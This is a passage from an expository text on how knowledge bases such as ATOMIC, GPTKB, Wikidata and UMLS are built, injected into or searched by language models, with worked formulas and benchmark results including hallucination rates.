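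ConceptNet also has less to add to large models, because they have already learned much of its subject matter from text. It would probably not prevent mistakes like the one about walking to the car wash. A triple linking "car wash" to "washing cars" would only repeat information the model already contains, and the model would still have to infer that the car needs to be taken there.

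## ATOMIC and the knowledge bases that language models write

ConceptNet mostly describes words and objects. It contains little about why people do things or what usually happens next, which is a large part of common sense. ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events, covers some of this. People wrote it by hand, and a language model later wrote a much larger collection using it as a pattern.

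### If-then statements from crowd workers

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, took about 24,000 short event phrases from stories, books and other sources and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Paid workers then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX would probably want to do next. This produced 877,108 triples with nine relations. The entry for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" reads:

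| Relation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why PersonX does it | To be nice |
| How PersonX feels afterwards | Good |
| How PersonY feels afterwards | Flattered |
| What PersonX wants to do next | Chat with PersonY |
| What happens to PersonY | PersonY smiles |
| What PersonY wants to do next | Compliment PersonX back |
| What PersonX is like | Flattering, caring |

The other two relations cover what PersonX has to do beforehand and what happens to PersonX as a result.

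PersonX and PersonY can stand for anybody, like x and y in Cyc's rules, but the answers are ordinary English phrases with no logical structure. Cyc needs six general rules to conclude that a parent smiles at a child's first step, whereas ATOMIC records that PersonY smiles after a compliment. Such entries take little time or training to write, but an event that nobody thought of has no entry. When other workers checked a sample, they considered 86.2 percent of the answers valid.

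### COMET and the case for hand-written knowledge

COMET was an attempt to fill in the missing events. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on 710,000 of ATOMIC's triples. The model received an event and a relation and had to predict the answer word by word. Training adjusted its weights to make this sum as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

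The sum runs over the words of the answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to each correct word, given everything before it. If the model assigns "flattered" a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

The researchers then asked COMET about events that were not in the training data. Judges accepted 77.5 percent of its top answers, not far below the 86.2 percent for human entries. This seemed to make hand-written knowledge much more useful, since a model could extend a limited number of human-written examples to new events.

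Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) made a stronger case in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*. They expanded ATOMIC to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, including what objects are used for and what can prevent an event. (They could not compare it with Cyc, because Cyc's research licence had been discontinued and a commercial one cost over $1 million.) They then trained BART, a model with about 400 million weights, on the expanded ATOMIC. Judges accepted 84.5 percent of its answers but only 73.0 percent of GPT-3's, although GPT-3 had over 400 times as many weights. Hwang and colleagues concluded that good hand-written knowledge was still valuable in the age of very large models.

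The accuracy of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. A program had extracted the TransOMCS collection from web text, and judges accepted only 41.7 percent of its entries. After training on TransOMCS, BART gave acceptable answers just 23.8 percent of the time.

But the comparison with GPT-3 was uneven. BART had trained on a huge number of answers in the style the judges would see, while GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. Hwang and colleagues acknowledged that the training might have taught BART an "interface", a way to express what it had already learned from text.

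Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, tested this by training models on only three examples of each relation, 69 in total. GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt instead. The table gives the percentage of answers that judges accepted.

| Model | Weights | No examples | Three per relation | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
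| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 36.6 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| BART | 0.4 billion | – | – | 84.5 |
| T5 | 11 billion | – | 75.7 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 39.9 | 71.7 | – |

With 69 examples, T5 came within 11 points of its score after full training. That few triples can't contain much about the events in the test, so T5 must have learned most of the relevant knowledge from ordinary text. Ma and colleagues' results with RoBERTa also suggest this, since ATOMIC's facts helped that model when written as practice questions but not as plain sentences.

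GPT-2 XL is an exception. It hardly improved with three examples per relation but gained 36 points from the full set. This weaker model may have learned facts from ATOMIC that T5 already had, or it may just have needed more practice with the format. Training it on the same number of triples with their answers shuffled between events would help distinguish these explanations.

### GPT-3 writes the triples

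If a large model has already learned most of this knowledge, it may be able to write the triples itself. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, tried this for seven of ATOMIC's relations:

1. They selected 100 good events from ATOMIC 2020. Each prompt contained ten of them, and GPT-3 continued the list. This produced 165,000 events.
2. They wrote a prompt with ten worked examples for each relation. For instance, before X goes jogging, X needs to put on running shoes. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten answers for every event and relation, which left 6.46 million triples after the removal of duplicates.
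3. People judged 10,000 of these triples. The researchers used the judgments to train a "critic", a RoBERTa model that predicts whether a person would accept a triple.
4. The critic scored every triple, and the researchers discarded those with low scores.
5. They trained GPT-2 XL on the rest.

The critic in effect turns GPT-3 into a more careful teacher:

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) · A(x)

Here A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts triple x and 0 otherwise. Suppose GPT-3 gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic rejects the first. The probabilities of the other two then rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

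The next table compares the results with the human-written triples for the same seven relations. The last column is the percentage of answers that judges accepted from GPT-2 XL after it had trained on each collection.

| Collection | Triples | Triples accepted | GPT-2 XL's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
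| Medium filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

After the strictest filtering, the machine-written collection was still four times as large as the human one and about ten points more accurate. West and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's triples cost about $6,000 and the human ones $40,000. GPT-2 XL also did better than GPT-3, which scored 73.3 percent on the same test.

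The comparison favours GPT-3 in that the researchers report no results for human triples after similar filtering, which would probably have made them more accurate too. GPT-3's triples were less varied than the human ones for some relations. Before filtering, its million answers about how PersonX feels afterwards contained about 2,000 different phrases, while 62,000 human answers contained about 12,000. For most other relations, GPT-3 produced more distinct answers than people had.

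People still did some essential work. They chose ATOMIC's relations, wrote the example events and answers, and judged the 10,000 triples used to train the critic. That is only one judgment for every 250 triples in the final collection, but without the critic, GPT-3's triples were less accurate than the human ones.

### Knowledge bases drawn wholly from models

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB without example triples or a fixed list of relations. They began by asking GPT-4o-mini for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush. A program then asked about other names that appeared in the answers, such as MIT, and repeated this for ten rounds, gathering facts about 2.9 million people, films, companies and other named things.

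In 2025 the group spent $14,000 to build a version of similar size from a stronger model, GPT-4.1 (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *GPTKB v1.5*). GPTKB 2.0 followed in August 2026 and gave each entry a short description, so that the system could tell Munich the city from *Munich* the film (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*).

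*OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025) is a dictionary rather than a collection of facts about named things. Bommarito used GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, to define 150,000 English words and phrases and link them to synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms.

| Knowledge base | Size | Cost and time | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | 101 million triples | $3,500, 27 hours | 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible, 7% false |
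| OpenGloss (2025) | 9.1 million links | Under $1,000, 96 hours | Faulty narrower terms in 53% of entries |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million triples | $6,992, 70 days | 94.5% true, 2.5% plausible, 1% implausible, 2% false |

The two GPTKB checks are not directly comparable. In 2024 a language model judged each triple from five short search results, and called it "plausible" if the results were consistent with it but did not confirm it. In 2026 people checked 200 triples against web sources. The descriptions also affected the ratings. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), an automatic judge rated 92.8 percent of triples true when it had the descriptions, but only 80 percent without them. For example, a judge that takes "Munich" to mean the city rather than the film will reject a triple that names the film's director.

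Two percent of 200 is only four triples, so the real rate of false triples could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. In all of GPTKB 2.0, that would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million false statements.

GPTKB 2.0 also has problems that checking triples one at a time does not reveal. In 9 of 100 sampled cases where the system matched a name to an existing entry with a different name, the match was wrong. The knowledge base lists 30 members of the eurozone, although there are 21. It has over 207,000 relations, including "distanceToDresden", where a general relation for the distance between any two places would be more useful.

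The 53 percent for OpenGloss looks worse than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 1,000 entries, and an entry has nine or ten links to narrower terms on average. If a single bad link was enough to flag an entry and errors were independent, an error rate of about 8 percent per link would produce that figure:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^9.5 ≈ 0.55

Bommarito also considered the checker too strict, since it flagged entries that put "dog" under "mammal" instead of "canine". But he found some clear mistakes, such as nouns given as broader terms for verbs, and left expert review for later. Another warning sign is that OpenGloss lists at least one opposite for 94 percent of its word meanings, although many words, such as "photosynthesis", have no obvious one. The model seems to have supplied opposites because the entry format had a field for them.

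Building such collections is becoming routine. *GPTKB Studio* (November 2026) describes a tool for extracting a knowledge base on any topic from any language model.

### What people are still needed for

These results could mean that people no longer need to write this kind of knowledge by hand. Hu and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for manual projects, while GPTKB cost about $0.0001 per triple confirmed as true. For everyday causes and effects like those in ATOMIC, GPT-3 with a critic could already write more accurate triples than crowd workers, and current models are far more capable. It would be hard to justify paying people to write another million entries of this kind.

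The other reading is that people are still needed to design the ontology, check the output and handle rare cases. Someone has to decide what is worth asking. Hwang and colleagues included a relation for things that can prevent an event because they wanted knowledge that models did not readily express. GPT-2 XL, without training on ATOMIC 2020, gave a plausible answer for this relation only 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for BART trained on it. GPTKB shows that a model can also invent its own relations, but the result needs a lot of cleaning up.

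Models can do much of the checking too. For GPTKB 2.0, the automatic judge and the human judges found similar proportions of true triples. But both relied on web pages, which are more useful for checking who directed a film than for checking common sense, because people seldom write down that cats breathe. West and colleagues' critic had to learn from people's own judgments instead. A stronger model might need fewer human judgments, but researchers would still need some to check its accuracy.

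Language models have more trouble with rare subjects. The 2024 GPTKB contains invented characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which look much like real entries. Hu and colleagues expected that larger models would still make such errors, but on more obscure subjects. The human check of GPTKB 2.0 is consistent with this. In the sample, 2 percent of all entries had no supporting evidence, compared with 4.6 percent of those missing from Wikidata, a large knowledge base that volunteers maintain. More than a third of GPTKB 2.0's entries are missing from Wikidata, and these could add the most new knowledge but are also the hardest to check for errors.

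The second reading therefore holds, but for much less human work than Lenat had in mind. A few people can design the questions and check samples while a model writes millions of entries.

However, a knowledge base that comes entirely from a model contains few facts that the model lacks. A smaller model can learn from it, as GPT-2 XL learned from GPT-3's triples, and people can search and correct it. But facts such as a hospital's new dosing rule or last week's election result have to come from outside the model, and somebody has to record them.

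## Wikidata: putting facts into a model or letting it look them up

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph of public facts that anyone can edit, from the same movement that produces Wikipedia. Volunteers agree on its relations, add facts and correct mistakes, but they also import whole datasets and run bots, which are programs that add or change statements in bulk. Wikidata is therefore only partly hand-built, because people can correct any statement but have not individually written or checked every one. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) classes Cyc as manually curated and Wikidata as crowd-sourced.

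In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) extracted the part of Wikidata whose entries also had a usable Wikipedia article, which came to about 4.6 million entries and 20.6 million triples. A third of the entries were people, and 8 percent were species or other biological groups. Films and towns were also common. Wikidata therefore consists mainly of facts about particular things, unlike Cyc, which is mostly general rules. Wikidata's editors can also attach details to a triple. For example, the statement that Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama includes the place of the wedding.

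A developer can train a model on these facts or let the model look them up when answering a question. Much of the early research focused on building the facts into the model.

### One song, three methods

The triple (Blowin' in the Wind, composer, Bob Dylan) can illustrate three methods from 2019 and 2020.

*ERNIE* (Zhang, Han et al., 2019) points out that Dylan wrote both "Blowin' in the Wind" and *Chronicles: Volume One*. Someone who has never heard of either cannot tell from the word "wrote" that one is a song and the other a book. A model that knows this can work out that Dylan is the song's composer and the book's author.

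The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, started by giving each of about 5 million Wikidata entries a vector of 100 numbers. They used a method called TransE, which also gives each relation a vector. It adjusts all the vectors until, for each triple, the first entry's vector h plus the relation's vector r lands close to the second entry's vector t. The error is the remaining distance:

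d = ‖h + r − t‖

Suppose the song is at (1, 2), "composer" is (3, −1) and Dylan is at (4, 1). Then h + r is (4, 1), which matches Dylan's position, so the error is 0. If Joan Baez is at (2, 3), the false triple that names her as the composer has an error of 2 + 2 = 4, the sum of the gaps in the two coordinates.

With this method, if Dylan composed a hundred songs and every triple fitted perfectly, all hundred songs would have the same vector, t − r. In practice the fit is approximate, and other facts about the songs help give them different vectors. But the vectors are still better at recording that something is a Dylan song than at recording how it differs from his other songs.

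ERNIE builds on BERT, Google's early language model. When a program finds the song's title in a text, it attaches the song's vector e to the first word of the title, which has its own vector w. The upper half of the network then blends the two:

m = f( A w + B e + b )

A and B are grids of numbers and b is a vector, all adjusted during training, and f is a simple function applied to each number. Two more steps turn the blend m into new vectors for the word and the song. During further training on Wikipedia, the researchers hid 15 percent of the links between names and entries and trained ERNIE to choose the right entry from those in the same passage. They pointed another 5 percent of the links to a wrong entry to train ERNIE to handle linking errors.

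KEPLER does not attach vectors to the text. It starts from RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, which reads the opening of the Wikipedia article about the song. RoBERTa's output serves as h, and its output for the article about Dylan serves as t. The TransE error then helps to train the language model itself. With one true triple and one false one, training tries to make this sum small:

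L = −log σ(γ − d) − log σ(d′ − γ)

Here d is the error of the true triple, d′ is the error of the false one, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin γ was 4 for the language tests. With the distances above, 0 for Dylan and 4 for Baez, the sum is about 0.71. If training moves Baez to a distance of 8, the sum falls to 0.04. The model is also still trained to restore hidden words in ordinary text, and training reduces the errors on both tasks together. The finished model runs like any other RoBERTa and needs no extra components.

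*Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) turned the triples into sentences. The resulting collection, KELM, covers about 45 million triples in 18 million sentences. The song's triple might become "Blowin' in the Wind was composed by Bob Dylan". The sentence might also include a release date, because the program combined up to five triples about the same subject.

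To train the language model that wrote the sentences, Agarwal and colleagues matched triples with sentences from Wikipedia. At first the model invented facts. Given only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, a wrestler from American Samoa, it described him as an Albanian actor. Wikipedia usually gives a person's occupation along with these dates, so the model had learned to add one. Brief training on a cleaner dataset reduced the problem, and a second model scored the sentences so that the worst 1 percent could be dropped. Human raters gave a sample of 200 sentences an average of 4.36 out of 5 for matching the meaning of the triples.

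Despite the title of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues added these sentences to a collection that a model searches, rather than training the model to fill in missing words in them. Their results are therefore evidence about lookup.

### What ERNIE and KEPLER gained

The scores below are out of 100 and combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. In Open Entity, the model has to say what kind of thing a name refers to. In TACRED, it has to identify the relation between two names in a sentence.

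| Model | Open Entity | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| ERNIE | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa as released | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa with KEPLER's extra text but no graph | 74.3 | 70.2 |
| KEPLER | 76.2 | 72.0 |

ERNIE gained 2 points on each test. It also gained 3.4 points on FewRel, another test of relations, and about 5 points in exact accuracy on FIGER, another test of types. The FIGER gain is rather uncertain because the test had only 563 examples. On general language tests, which seldom depend on facts about particular things, ERNIE did about as well as BERT.

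The size of KEPLER's gain depends on which RoBERTa it is compared with. It beat the released RoBERTa by 0.8 and 1.3 points, and a RoBERTa trained further on the same extra text as KEPLER by 1.9 and 1.8. The second comparison is a better test of the graph because both models saw the extra text. But that text made RoBERTa slightly worse, and Wang and colleagues had the resources to use only about a tenth as much text as RoBERTa's original developers. Someone choosing between KEPLER and the released RoBERTa would get only the smaller gain.

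Training on 20 million triples also did little to improve KEPLER's recall of facts. In a test of filling in blanks such as "Paris is the capital of ___", KEPLER got 24.6 percent of the questions based on Wikidata facts right, compared with 24.7 percent for the released RoBERTa and 31.1 percent for BERT. KEPLER did improve on questions from another source, from 9.1 to 14.3 percent. On a version of TACRED that showed only the two names in each sentence, it beat the RoBERTa trained on the same extra text by 2.1 points, so the triples probably did add some knowledge about the names to its weights.

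Wang and colleagues expected the graph to help most with rare names, which seldom appear in ordinary text. They divided the names in TACRED into five groups by how often Wikipedia links to them. KEPLER's advantage was 0.6 points for the rarest fifth and 0.1 to 0.4 points for the others. The rarest names gained the most, as expected, but the difference is too small to mean much.

### How much of the graph the models took in

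Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure which triples had changed a model. They examined ERNIE and K-Adapter. K-Adapter keeps RoBERTa's weights fixed and trains three extra layers on sentences matched to Wikidata triples.

They compared each name's vector in the plain model with its vector in the enhanced one. A small network had to predict the enhanced vector from the plain vectors of the name and its neighbours in the graph. At its centre is a weighted sum:

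sᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

The sum runs over name i and its neighbours j, xⱼ is a plain vector, W is a grid of numbers that training adjusts, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. If the vector for Kirkcaldy helps predict the new vector for Adam Smith, the model has probably learned something that connects them. Hou and colleagues counted a triple as taken in if its weight was above 0.1, and the triple for Adam Smith's birthplace had a weight of 0.108.

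By this measure, both systems absorbed less than 30 percent of the triples. K-Adapter absorbed about 11 percent of the birthplaces in its training data, but fewer than one in ten thousand dates of birth or death. Including a fact in more sentences did not help, as the correlation between the number of sentences and the weight was almost exactly zero.

The threshold makes these percentages hard to interpret. Because the weights for each name add up to 1, no more than nine of its neighbours can have a weight above 0.1. All three neighbours of a little-known village could exceed the threshold, but at most nine of a country's thousands could. This may partly explain why K-Adapter appeared to learn so few facts about which country something is in. The measure also ignores relation labels, so it cannot distinguish a person's birthplace from their place of death.

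A second experiment depends less on the exact percentages. Hou and colleagues retrained K-Adapter on only the tenth of its text that matched the triples it had apparently learned. Its score hardly changed, moving from 75.94 to 75.95 on Open Entity and from 76.69 to 76.59 on FIGER. They also retrained ERNIE with 62 percent of its entity vectors, and it gained 1.4 points on one test and lost 0.5 on the other. When they instead removed the knowledge the models had apparently learned, both did much worse. Most of K-Adapter's text was therefore unnecessary for these tests.

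### If random facts help as much

Neither experiment replaced the right facts with wrong ones. Fu and colleagues did this in the control test described earlier, in which ERNIE did as well on Open Entity with random facts as with matching ones. They ran each version five times, and the variation between runs implies a margin of error of about half a point. The right facts may therefore have helped slightly, but they cannot explain most of the gain. On TACRED, ERNIE scored about 63.8 with either kind of fact, below plain BERT's 66.0, although those scores varied widely between runs.

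If random facts help as much as matching ones, a developer might get the same benefit without maintaining a knowledge graph or writing a program to link names to entries. Random facts are also an easy control to run, since only the input has to change.

ERNIE may still have learned something from Wikidata. Fu and colleagues changed the facts during fine-tuning and testing, after ERNIE had trained on Wikipedia with mostly correct entries attached, so both versions could use whatever it had learned by then. The tests may also have been easy to pass without the attached facts, because a sentence often makes clear what kind of thing a name refers to.

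The evidence from FewRel is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the entity vectors during fine-tuning lowered ERNIE's score from 88.3 to 85.8, compared with 84.9 for plain BERT. This suggests that the vectors mattered, but removing them also takes away an input the network was built to use, so replacing them with random vectors would be a better control.

Fu and colleagues did find a kind of knowledge that worked better when it matched the text than when it was random. Instead of attaching many Wikidata triples to a text about Grumpy Cat, they attached one that gives her type, (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). The types came from Wikidata and the broader categories from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary with only about 117,000 concepts. On FewRel, BERT scored 84.9 on its own, 87.3 with matching types and 83.4 with random ones. On Open Entity, the difference between matching and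 random types was only 0.4 points.

This fits the Dylan example, where the useful fact is that one title is a song and the other a book. The model does not need the song's release date or record label to identify the relation. When Fu and colleagues attached more Wikidata triples for each name, the advantage of matching facts over random ones generally shrank.

### Searching Wikidata and Wikipedia together

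The evidence for lookup is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used REALM, a Google model that searches a collection of documents and takes its answers from them. They changed the collection but not the text REALM used to learn to predict hidden words. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Documents the model could search | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | Google-RE | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
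| None (BERT-large, a different model) | – | – | 10.5 | 32.3 |
| Wikipedia | 38.8 | 40.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Wikidata as sentences | 22.6 | 41.2 | 62.8 | 57.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata as raw triples | 40.3 | 42.9 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata as sentences | 41.5 | 43.9 | 80.3 | 69.1 |

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. WebQuestions also comes from Google, but its questions suit a knowledge graph. Google-RE asks where and when people were born and where they died, and T-REx asks about a wider range of facts.

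REALM did about as well on WebQuestions when it searched only Wikidata as when it searched Wikipedia, but it did much worse on Natural Questions. People ask about many things that nobody has recorded as a triple, such as why something happened or how it works. REALM did best on all four tests when it searched both sources.

The largest gain, 13 points, was on Google-RE, because Wikidata records the details about people that it tests. For dates of birth alone, accuracy rose from 49 to 77 percent, which random facts seem unlikely to explain. On Natural Questions the gain was only 2.6 points, and it would be about 1 point if measured against the 40.4 percent originally reported for REALM with Wikipedia alone. Raw triples produced about two-thirds of the gain on Google-RE and just over half on Natural Questions. Turning them into sentences produced the rest.

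These models are old, and current ones have learned many more facts from text. A fair test would ask one current model the same questions with Wikidata, with ordinary documents and with neither. It should also include altered facts, like those Pham and colleagues used in GRACE, to check that the model relies on what it looks up.

### From a question to a query

Searching sentences works well when one sentence contains the answer. Other questions require several facts, and a database can combine them. Take the question "Where was the composer of 'Blowin' in the Wind' born?" In simplified notation, the query is:

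(Blowin' in the Wind, composer, ?x)
(?x, place of birth, ?y)

The database finds values of x and y that fit both lines and returns Duluth, Minnesota, as y. Programs usually query Wikidata in a language called SPARQL, using a code for each entry and relation. A language model can write SPARQL, but one wrong code can produce a wrong answer or none.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *KnowledGPT*, let the model use ordinary names instead. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, writes a short program. For the Dylan question, a simplified version would be:

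```
composer = find_entity_or_value(["Blowin' in the Wind"], ["composer", "written by"])
birthplace = find_entity_or_value(composer, ["place of birth", "born in"])
```

The system then runs the program:

1. It searches the knowledge base for entries called "Blowin' in the Wind", which might include the song and an album.
2. GPT-4 reads a short description of each and chooses the song.
3. The system compares "composer" and "written by" with every relation in the song's triples and picks the one closest in meaning. This gives Bob Dylan.
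4. The second line does the same with Dylan's entry and gives Duluth.
5. The system adds these results to GPT-4's input, and GPT-4 writes the answer.

The third step can return the wrong relation without warning, because the published procedure picks the closest relation even if it is a poor match. If the song's entry had no composer, the system might return the performer instead, who is often a different person when the song is a cover. GPT-4 would then have to detect the mistake from the record of the search. If GPT-4 judges the results inadequate, it answers from its own weights, which brings back the risk that lookup was supposed to reduce.

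Triples also leave out a lot. Wang and colleagues give the example of Socrates' experience as a soldier, which is hard to express in three parts. KnowledGPT therefore lets users store longer passages in a personal knowledge base, under headings such as "Socrates, military service".

The Wikidata Embedding Project, which Wikimedia's German chapter launched in 2025, gives Wikidata's entries vectors that reflect their meaning, so a program can search for an entry by description when it does not know the exact name.

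KBLaM, a system that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, does without a written query. It turns each triple into a key vector, which might stand for "composer of Blowin' in the Wind", and a value vector, which stands for "Bob Dylan". The model reads them through its attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that let each word draw on information from other words. For the triples alone, the calculation is roughly:

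output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

Here q is a vector from the question, and k and v are the keys and values. If q·k is 3 for the triple naming the song's composer and 0 for the only other triple, Dylan's value gets about 95 percent of the weight. An editor can change a fact by replacing its two vectors, without retraining the model. The triples do not have to attend to one another, so the computation grows in proportion to their number. In an ordinary prompt, each word attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. However, a vector may not preserve exact details, such as a date.

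### How often current models guess

Lookup is useful only if models still lack facts. The human check of GPTKB 2.0 suggested that they do, especially on obscure subjects.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy for leading models. Models have to answer without searching and are told to answer only if they are confident.

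A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 4 partly correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 16. Its rate is 20 / 40, or 50 percent, although it answered only 20 percent of all the questions incorrectly. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, so the firm also reports an index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In this example, the index is 60 - 20, or 40.

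The rates differ greatly between recent models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the firm's figures were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 percent, higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

Knowing more facts does not stop a model from guessing. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its index is 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly (68 − 46). Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered incorrectly, is therefore about 69 percent (22 / 32). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, so it must have given fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1.

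The best accuracy in the 2025 paper was 39 percent, so models have learned much more since then. But even the most accurate newer model missed about a third of the questions. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a model would miss far fewer in everyday use.

The hallucination rate also matters for lookup, because a model has to detect when it needs to search. Suppose a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly, and would search for all of them except those it would answer wrongly. It would search for 41 at GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and 96 at Gemini 4 Argon's. The test does not allow search tools, though, and models may behave differently when they have one. A developer could also require a search for every factual question, but this would take extra time and money on questions the model could have answered alone.

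Wikidata could supply only some of the missing answers. It is a good source for a minor politician's date of birth, but it is unlikely to contain the heat content of coke or the type of error a particular line of JavaScript produces. A model would need to search an engineering table or JavaScript's documentation for those.

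## UMLS: training a medical model on paths through a knowledge graph

The main specialist source in medicine is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) first released in 1990. Its purpose is narrower than Cyc's. It connects the different names that hospitals, insurers and researchers use for the same disease, so "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" all belong to one concept. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the May 2026 edition contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues point out in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) that each vocabulary keeps its own meanings, so UMLS is not a single ontology.

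The best-known attempt to train a language model on UMLS used only a small extract. Yasunaga and colleagues had prepared it in 2021 so that QA-GNN could answer medical questions as well as common-sense ones. They joined one UMLS vocabulary, the Diseases Database, to DrugBank, a separate database of medicines. NLM credits the Diseases Database to a London company and dates the edition to 2000. The combined graph has 9,958 concepts and 44,561 links, such as (aspirin, may treat, myocardial infarction). Because it has less than 0.3 percent as many concepts as UMLS, we can learn little about UMLS as a whole from results with this graph.

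### From a path to a training question

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, argue that ordinary text does not teach a subject from the ground up, as a textbook does. They wanted a model to learn simple facts and then practise combining them. Their method resembles Lenat and Marcus's proposal that Cyc write training text, and Ma and colleagues had already made practice questions from ConceptNet. The medical questions are longer, though, and come with written-out reasoning:

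1. A program picks a starting concept, favouring those it has rarely used. A concept that has appeared in f earlier paths gets a weight of 1/(f + 1), so an unused concept is five times as likely to be picked as one that has appeared four times.
2. The program chooses a length of one, two or three links, each equally likely, and follows random links without visiting any concept twice.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, turns the path into a multiple-choice question about a patient. The question has to connect the first concept to the last without stating how they are related.
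4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, receives the question and the path and writes out the reasoning. Its instructions forbid it to mention the path.
5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and another model, Qwen 2.5-72B, judge whether the question, reasoning and answer are correct and follow from the path. The item stays only if both approve.

The researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 24,000 of these items and called the result QwQ-Med-3. Training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

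One of their test questions, made in the same way, comes from this path:

adrenal cortical carcinoma ← may treat – mitotane – may cause → hypercholesterolemia

One question describes a woman with advanced cancer of the adrenal gland who starts the standard treatment. Six months later, the tumour is stable and her hormones are under control, but her cholesterol has risen despite a low-fat diet. The most likely cause is a side effect of her medicine, mitotane. The question never names the drug, so a model has to identify both the drug and its side effects. The original QwQ model mentioned mitotane in its reasoning but did not establish whether it affects cholesterol, and chose a wrong answer, while QwQ-Med-3 answered correctly.

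Other paths are poor guides to reasoning. One training path runs from Au-Kline syndrome to droopy eyelids, to Turner syndrome, to elbows that angle outward. Both syndromes can cause droopy eyelids, but that is no reason to move from one diagnosis to the other. The question built from this path describes a girl with droopy eyelids and several other signs, and asks what else a doctor would probably find. The intended answer is the angled elbows, but another option, a webbed neck and short stature, also fits Turner syndrome. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between them on the basis that more than half of patients have the angled elbows and a quarter to a half have the webbed neck. The graph contains no such frequencies. Both graders accepted the question even though the graph records only that a disease may cause a sign, which is often too little to determine the "most likely" answer that these questions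 ask for.

### ICD-Bench and the outside tests

Dedhia and colleagues used the same graph to build ICD-Bench, a benchmark of 3,675 questions. It has 245 questions in each of 15 categories from the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's standard list. Each question is based on a path of two to five links.

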